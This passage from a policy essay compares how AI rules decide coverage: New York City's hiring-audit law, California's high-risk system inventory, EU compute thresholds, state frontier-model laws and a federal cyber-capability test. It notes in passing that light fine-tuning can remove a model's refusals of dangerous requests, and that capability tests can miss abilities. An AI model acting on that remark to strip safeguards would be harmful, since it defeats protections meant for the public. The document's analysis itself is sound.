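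There is also evidence about *v*. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, but US regulators have a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination: they divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 0.8 may prompt an investigation. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. An employer with a bad result may rather risk a city fine than publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

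A longer search found more audits, but still not many. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report estimated that over 98% used applicant-tracking software. Some of that software may only store and sort applications, so the 98% can't be used as an estimate of *q*. Even the posted audits are hard to count, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

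### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The city's agency had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

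The two reviews covered the same employers under the same law and differed only in who did them, so the comparison is good evidence that the city's checks were weak. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But no court has confirmed the 17 potential problems. And if all 32 companies had posted audits, as DLA Piper's description implies, the comparison covers only employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. It can't show how many of the employers that posted nothing should have posted something.

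The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. Better call routing would fix only part of this, because employers notify applicants only if they accept that the law covers their tool. Applicants who aren't notified are less likely to complain, so complaints tend to miss the employers that wrongly decided the law doesn't cover them.

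The financial risk of staying silent was small. Wright and colleagues calculate that a violation lasting a whole year could cost an employer at most $547,500. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $5,475, which could easily be less than the price of an audit and a lawyer.

The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. These steps don't change the three-part test. The interviews matter most because whether the rule covers a tool depends on how managers use it, which websites don't show.

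Enforcement appears to be getting tougher in 2026. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run the New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 for most of the year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and a new data-analysis division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. It isn't yet clear whether these changes have led to penalties under the law.

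### California's count of zero

Government agencies also classify their own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use, much as the federal government does for its inventory. California is a better test of self-classification because its agencies answered the same question twice.

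A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list every *high-risk automated decision system* in state agencies each year. To count, a system must produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces human discretion in a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect". Examples include decisions about jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law doesn't say the output must "substantially" help, so a score can count even if an official weighs it against many other things. But like Local Law 144, the law covers only software derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI.

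The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) gives the results of the first survey. The department asked 204 agencies, of which 198 replied, and none of those reported a high-risk system.

Journalists at CalMatters (2025) quickly named two agencies whose answers looked wrong. The corrections department used software, including a product called COMPAS, to score most people in prison on their risk of reoffending. The unemployment office had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters in 2020, when it paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the winter holidays. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The office wouldn't tell CalMatters whether it still used the tool, so its answer for 2024 could have been correct.

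The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that his department, the California Department of Technology, knew only what agencies reported, and that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives useful examples, including generative AI that ranks résumés when an employee relies on the scores to reject people, but it tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers.

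### From zero to six

The second survey found six high-risk systems in use, at three agencies. California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists them:

| Agency | System | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | COMPAS | Which rehabilitation programs a person needs |
| Corrections | California Static Risk Assessment | Who gets priority for education and who can't join a reentry program |
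| Corrections | Parole violation and discharge tool | How to respond to a violation; whether to end parole |
| State university | Proctorio | Whether a student cheated in an online exam |
| State university | Turnitin's AI-writing detector | Whether AI wrote a student's essay |
| Unemployment office | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Which claimants must supply more information |

COMPAS is the most informative entry. The corrections department has used it for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so it was already in use when the department reported having no high-risk systems. The legal definition was the same in both years, so the first answer of "none" came from how the department classified its software.

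The reason the answer changed is less clear. KPBS reports that the technology department credited a more thorough review, including meetings with agencies. But the checks described in the inventory start with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so they can remove a system that doesn't belong on the list but can't find one that an agency left off. The department also sent more detailed instructions and let agencies add systems after the deadline, and the press coverage may have made some officials look again.

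The checks led six agencies to withdraw seven systems, and most of their reasons are convincing. Two traffic tools inform road research and don't affect any particular driver. A science center's camera software includes automated decision features, but the center has turned them off and doesn't plan to use them, so counting the whole product would have been a mistake.

A health agency gave two reasons for withdrawing its funding portal. It said that the portal did not materially affect any individual, and that the portal used no machine learning, statistics or AI "in determining eligibility". The second reason would also exclude a system like Robodebt, however many people it harmed.

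Of the 175 agencies that answered the second survey, 165 reported nothing at any stage. Six is therefore a minimum, though it may be close to the true number, since many of those agencies are small bodies such as river conservancies and licensing boards. The list also omits local governments, the courts and the University of California, because the law doesn't cover them.

General-purpose assistants are harder to count. KPBS notes that Poppy, the state's own AI assistant, and the state university's contract for ChatGPT don't appear in the inventory. Neither belongs there just because it exists, since most people use such tools for drafting and research. But one university campus built a customized chatbot to check whether job applicants met the minimum qualifications, then dropped it in October 2025. The inventory includes that chatbot because it was a named project, whereas a manager who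 pasted the same applications into an ordinary chatbot would have no project to report.

### Sorting systems under the AI Act

Even an agency that isn't trying to avoid the duties can misclassify its software, because the rule is hard to apply. The best evidence comes from attempts to classify real products under drafts of the EU's AI Act.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 systems used in business by risk. It judged that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety.

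appliedAI works with companies that wanted clearer and lighter rules, so it had some reason to emphasize the confusion. But academics ran into similar trouble. Marc Hauer, Katharina Zweig and colleagues went through a public list of German AI products and projects with experts in computing and law. They estimated that the draft Act would regulate only about 30% of them, and found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. In an earlier appliedAI survey, 33% of 113 European AI startups expected their own systems to be high-risk, far more than the European Commission had assumed.

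The three results measure different things, and none of the samples represents all AI products. The results also predate the final Article 6(3), which takes some listed uses out of the high-risk category. That exemption may settle some doubts about classification, but it adds new ones about whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory". Because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, nobody can yet compare these estimates with what companies do when a classification costs them money.

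### Which explanations the evidence supports

Low counts in New York and California could have four causes, and the evidence separates them better in California.

| Possible cause | New York City's employers | California's agencies |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is narrow | Likely to matter, but nobody has measured how many tools it leaves out | Can't explain the rise from zero to six, because the definition didn't change |
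| Organizations classify themselves out | 23 of 26 said they were outside; nobody checked | Shown for COMPAS |
| Enforcement is weak | Shown for the posted audits; unknown for silent employers | Nobody is known to have checked the answers of "none" |
| Few systems qualify | Possible | Wrong as an explanation of the zero; possible for the low total since |

In New York, the effects of the rule's narrow threshold are especially hard to separate from the effects of letting employers classify themselves. If an employer says that its managers give a tool's score no more weight than the interview, the rule may not cover that use, or the employer may be wrong about how its managers decide. Only someone who can inspect the hiring process can tell which. More fines for badly prepared audits wouldn't help, because they would fall on employers that had already come forward.

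It would help more to record why a tool was judged to fall outside the law. California published the reasons for its seven withdrawals, so a reader can accept the one about traffic research and question the one about the funding portal. New York could ask employers that use scoring or ranking software to keep a short note of what the tool does, who sees its output and why they think the law doesn't apply. This would cost much less than a bias audit. An inspector could then compare the note with how the hiring manager used her list of 200 applicants.

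## Triggers based on capability, computing power and developer size

Several recent laws impose duties on a model's developer once the model or the company passes some measure of size, whatever products the model ends up in. If lawmakers regulate the company that trained the model behind the hiring manager's assistant, they don't need to know how she used her list.

These laws mostly address a different kind of harm. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One example is expert-level help with a biological weapon. An unfair job rejection falls far below that threshold, so it would be wrong to fault the act for not catching one.

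Lawmakers mostly base the trigger for such a law on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP. They use it as a stand-in for what the model can do, which would be the natural trigger but can't be tested before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what people can measure.

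### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about six operations: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. This gives a rule of thumb for ordinary language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

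6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer can check this against its hardware. If 6,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10^24 operations. The EU accepts either method and expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A 30% error wouldn't move this model across any of the main thresholds.

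| Threshold | The 70-billion-parameter model | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU) | 63 times the threshold | Probably a general-purpose AI model |
| 10^25 (EU) | 63% of the threshold | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | 6.3% of the threshold | A "frontier model", if it is also general enough |

### What the EU does with the number

The AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concluded that it couldn't list those tasks precisely, so it chose a simpler test. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as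 typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data. By the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens.

The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. The 70-billion-parameter model clearly qualifies if it can do the usual range of language tasks. Its developer must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

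The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines have been possible since August 2, 2026.

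A developer can try to show that its model is large but not among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards make an advanced model harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legal test is therefore capability, and the compute figure mainly determines who has to produce the evidence.

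Compute works well as a trigger because the developer knows it early. Companies reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects an estimate before the run starts. The developer must keep counting compute after that, because later training adds to the same model's total. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 9 trillion tokens would take its total past 10^25 floating-point operations.

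### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

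For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Suppose a payroll software company adapts the model with a billion tokens of personnel documents. It uses about one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

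A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For the 70-billion-parameter model, using the 10^23 figure reduces the threshold from 5 trillion training tokens to about 80 billion. A developer that keeps its training data secret can therefore lower the threshold at which its customers become providers by a factor of more than 60.

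A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

The one-third test is a better measure of the effort spent modifying a model than of the danger that results. A small amount of further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests while adding almost nothing to the total compute. The Commission could still classify the company that did this training as a provider, since the test is indicative and the underlying question includes systemic risk. But a company that relied on the compute threshold would have no reason to expect this.

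### One model in thousands of products

Suppose 5,000 office products contain the same general-purpose model. A rule triggered by the label "AI system" could impose duties for each product. The EU's model rules impose one set of duties on the model's developer, however many products contain the model. When the vendor adds the assistant to the hiring manager's spreadsheet or removes it, her employer's duties under these rules don't change.

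The duties also remain if the developer sells the model only inside its own software, because the Commission treats this as placing the model on the market.

Embedding can shift the model provider's duties to the software company in one situation. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and a software company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the software company becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document training it did not do and may know little about. An accounting software company should therefore check whether the license excludes the EU before it chooses a cheap foreign model.

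None of this helps a family when a simple program refuses its benefit claim. The eligibility calculator was not trained, so its training compute is zero. The bank's credit score has three parameters. Even if fitting them took a thousand passes through 100,000 past loans, the rule of thumb gives about 2 × 10^9 operations, and 10^23 is about 50 trillion times that. A benefits office could also use a small language model, with a billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, to recommend which claims to refuse. Training that model would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would probably not be covered either.

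Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because no threshold above zero covers a formula that someone typed in. Regulating these programs requires a rule about decisions that affect individuals. The manager's 200 applicants need the same kind of rule, even though a large model ranked them. The developer's documentation goes to regulators and companies that build on the model, but the applicants receive no notice or explanation.

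### How many models exceed the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. The paper projects the total computing power available for AI, estimates how much will go into training, and divides that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

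| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The only count from 2026 is less precise. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful" and reported projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Leading developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, and the true number may well be higher.

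The number of models the EU will regulate may also differ from Kumar and Manning's forecasts. Their database includes only notable models, which makes the forecasts somewhat low. But some of the models they count may never reach the EU market, or may not be general-purpose.

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more computing power, so a rule that lawmakers wrote for a few exceptional models gradually comes to cover ordinary ones.

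### Capable models below the threshold

Compute thresholds can also cover too few models. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by two thirds every year. An ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's. The number of regulated models could rise over those three years even as a growing number of equally capable models fell below the thresholds.

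*Distillation* is another way to get below a threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model acquires some of the large one's ability with little computing power. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such output takes only 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold.

The EU also counts the operations used to generate training data toward the 10^25 presumption, even if the developer throws the data away. If the large model has a trillion parameters and uses about two operations per parameter to write a token, writing those 2 trillion tokens adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is still less than half of 10^25. The EU doesn't count the operations used to generate data that is already publicly available, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains.

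New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature removed this clause in March 2026 to bring the act closer to California's. The change made it easier to follow both states' rules, but it also removed the only part of the act aimed at small, capable copies.

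Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first works through the problem in 50,000 tokens. The second answer may be much better, although the training compute is the same. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models for similar reasons, although those models were clearly at the frontier. California counts reinforcement learning, which covers the training that teaches a model to reason but not the computation the model uses afterwards.

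### Should the threshold move?

Raising the threshold over time could limit the growing count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this so that regulation affects only a small number of frontier systems. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for.

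A moving threshold keeps the workload steady, but a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has this problem, since the Commission says the level is not fixed. As the most advanced models improve, the developer of an older model could argue that the model no longer belongs among them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well society has adapted to the older model's abilities, and neither the size of the largest training run nor the model's own compute measures that.

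From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can adopt any changes. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

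The three state laws use almost the same trigger. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained one and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
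| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Other differences | Protects whistleblowers | Large developers must register and pay a fee; exempts academic research | Protects whistleblowers |

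Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the audits and bars developers from tying the auditor's pay to the result.

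The California and New York acts still define an AI model, in terms that closely follow the OECD's definition. A trained spam filter would meet this definition, but training one takes far fewer operations than the acts' threshold of 10^26, so the definition has almost no effect on who is covered.

The word "foundation" could matter more, because a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general use. In theory, a company could use 10^26 operations to train a model only on biological data and argue that none of the three laws covers it, even though help with biological weapons is among the dangers listed in them.

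All three states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 2 × 10^25 for later training, its model becomes a frontier model during that later training. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune other developers' models to check whether they are covered too. In California and New York, they probably aren't if they add only a little computing power, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". The Illinois definition lacks those words, so this is less certain there.

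### Revenue as a measure of size

A revenue threshold is easy to check, since the figure is in a company's accounts, and it spares small firms the cost of paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, train a model using more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing in its first year. It would be a frontier developer, but none of the three states would require it to publish a safety framework, and Illinois wouldn't require it to hire an auditor.

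Under New York's original act, this start-up would have counted as a large developer. The act covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power, with at least one frontier model costing over $5 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's revenue test. Spending is a better measure of what a company can build, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

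California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. Starting with a narrower law is reasonable, provided that somebody is watching the smaller companies, but the act only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

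*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends crude thresholds for light duties, such as registering a model with the government, because a wrongly included developer loses very little. For rules that would prevent a company from releasing a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can adapt. The three state laws mostly impose light duties. New York's original act also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed that ban as well.

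### Regulating the company as a whole

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed *entity-based regulation*, which would make the company, rather than the model, the regulated unit. Duties would apply to a company based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research and development. They would cover how the company runs its business as well as the models it releases.

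*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for basing the trigger on the company rather than the model. First, frontier AI advances so fast that a threshold for models is soon out of date. Second, models may stop being fixed if developers find ways to let them keep learning after release. A regulator would then struggle to say when one model ended and the next began, whereas it can usually still find a company that has changed.

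The approach also works for dangers that arise before a model is released. If thieves steal a model from a developer's servers, or the developer's own staff misuse it, the company's security and management matter more than whether the model was on sale. The state laws already partly address these dangers by requiring large developers to provide information about internal use.

A spending test, like a revenue test, misses a small company that distills a capable model or modifies one it has downloaded. Supporters can reply that the largest companies will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so supervising them gives everyone else some warning. This is plausible, but the warning doesn't help much if a small company copies the ability within months.

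Measuring the spending would also bring back the problem of defining AI. A laboratory that only trains models is easy to classify. But a large office software company might have thousands of engineers adding AI features to spreadsheets, email and accounting tools, and someone would have to decide how much of their pay counts as AI research. As embedded AI spreads, nearly all of such a company's research budget could qualify, even if it trains no large models. Combining the spending test with a compute threshold would exclude that company, but the rule would then depend on compute again.

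### Testing what a model can do

Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks call for stronger security and tighter release controls once a model reaches certain capabilities. The state laws build on this practice. They use compute and revenue to determine which developers must have a framework, and each developer then describes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

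The federal government chose a more direct test in June 2026. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute or revenue figure.

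Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The relevant section of the order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licensing requirement. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, whose apparent skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed officials.

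A trigger based only on cyber capabilities could cover a small distilled model that falls below every compute threshold, if it is good enough at hacking. It could also leave out a huge model that isn't. The ability to help design a pathogen would not bring a model under this trigger.

The result of a capability test also depends on how hard the evaluators try. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Evaluators who allow 10 attempts have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while those who allow 200 have a 98% chance. Better instructions or software tools could also raise the 2%. Although a success proves that the model has the ability, evaluators who see none may simply have stopped too soon, and an attacker with more time or money may get further.

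A developer can reduce this uncertainty, but not remove it, by testing with generous budgets and repeating the tests when new tools appear. Because the developer pays for the tests itself, it has some reason to stop early. The benchmark in the federal order gives more of the work to the government.

Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it, and avoids publishing a guide to useful attacks. It also prevents outsiders from checking how the NSA uses its discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the process was vague and could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in dispute with. If the NSA raised or lowered the level, coverage would change even though the order's text stayed the same, and the public might never find out.

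A developer can work out which compute thresholds a model will cross before training it, from its parameter count and the number of training tokens. But to learn whether the federal order covers the model, the developer has to ask the government, which the order doesn't require it to do.
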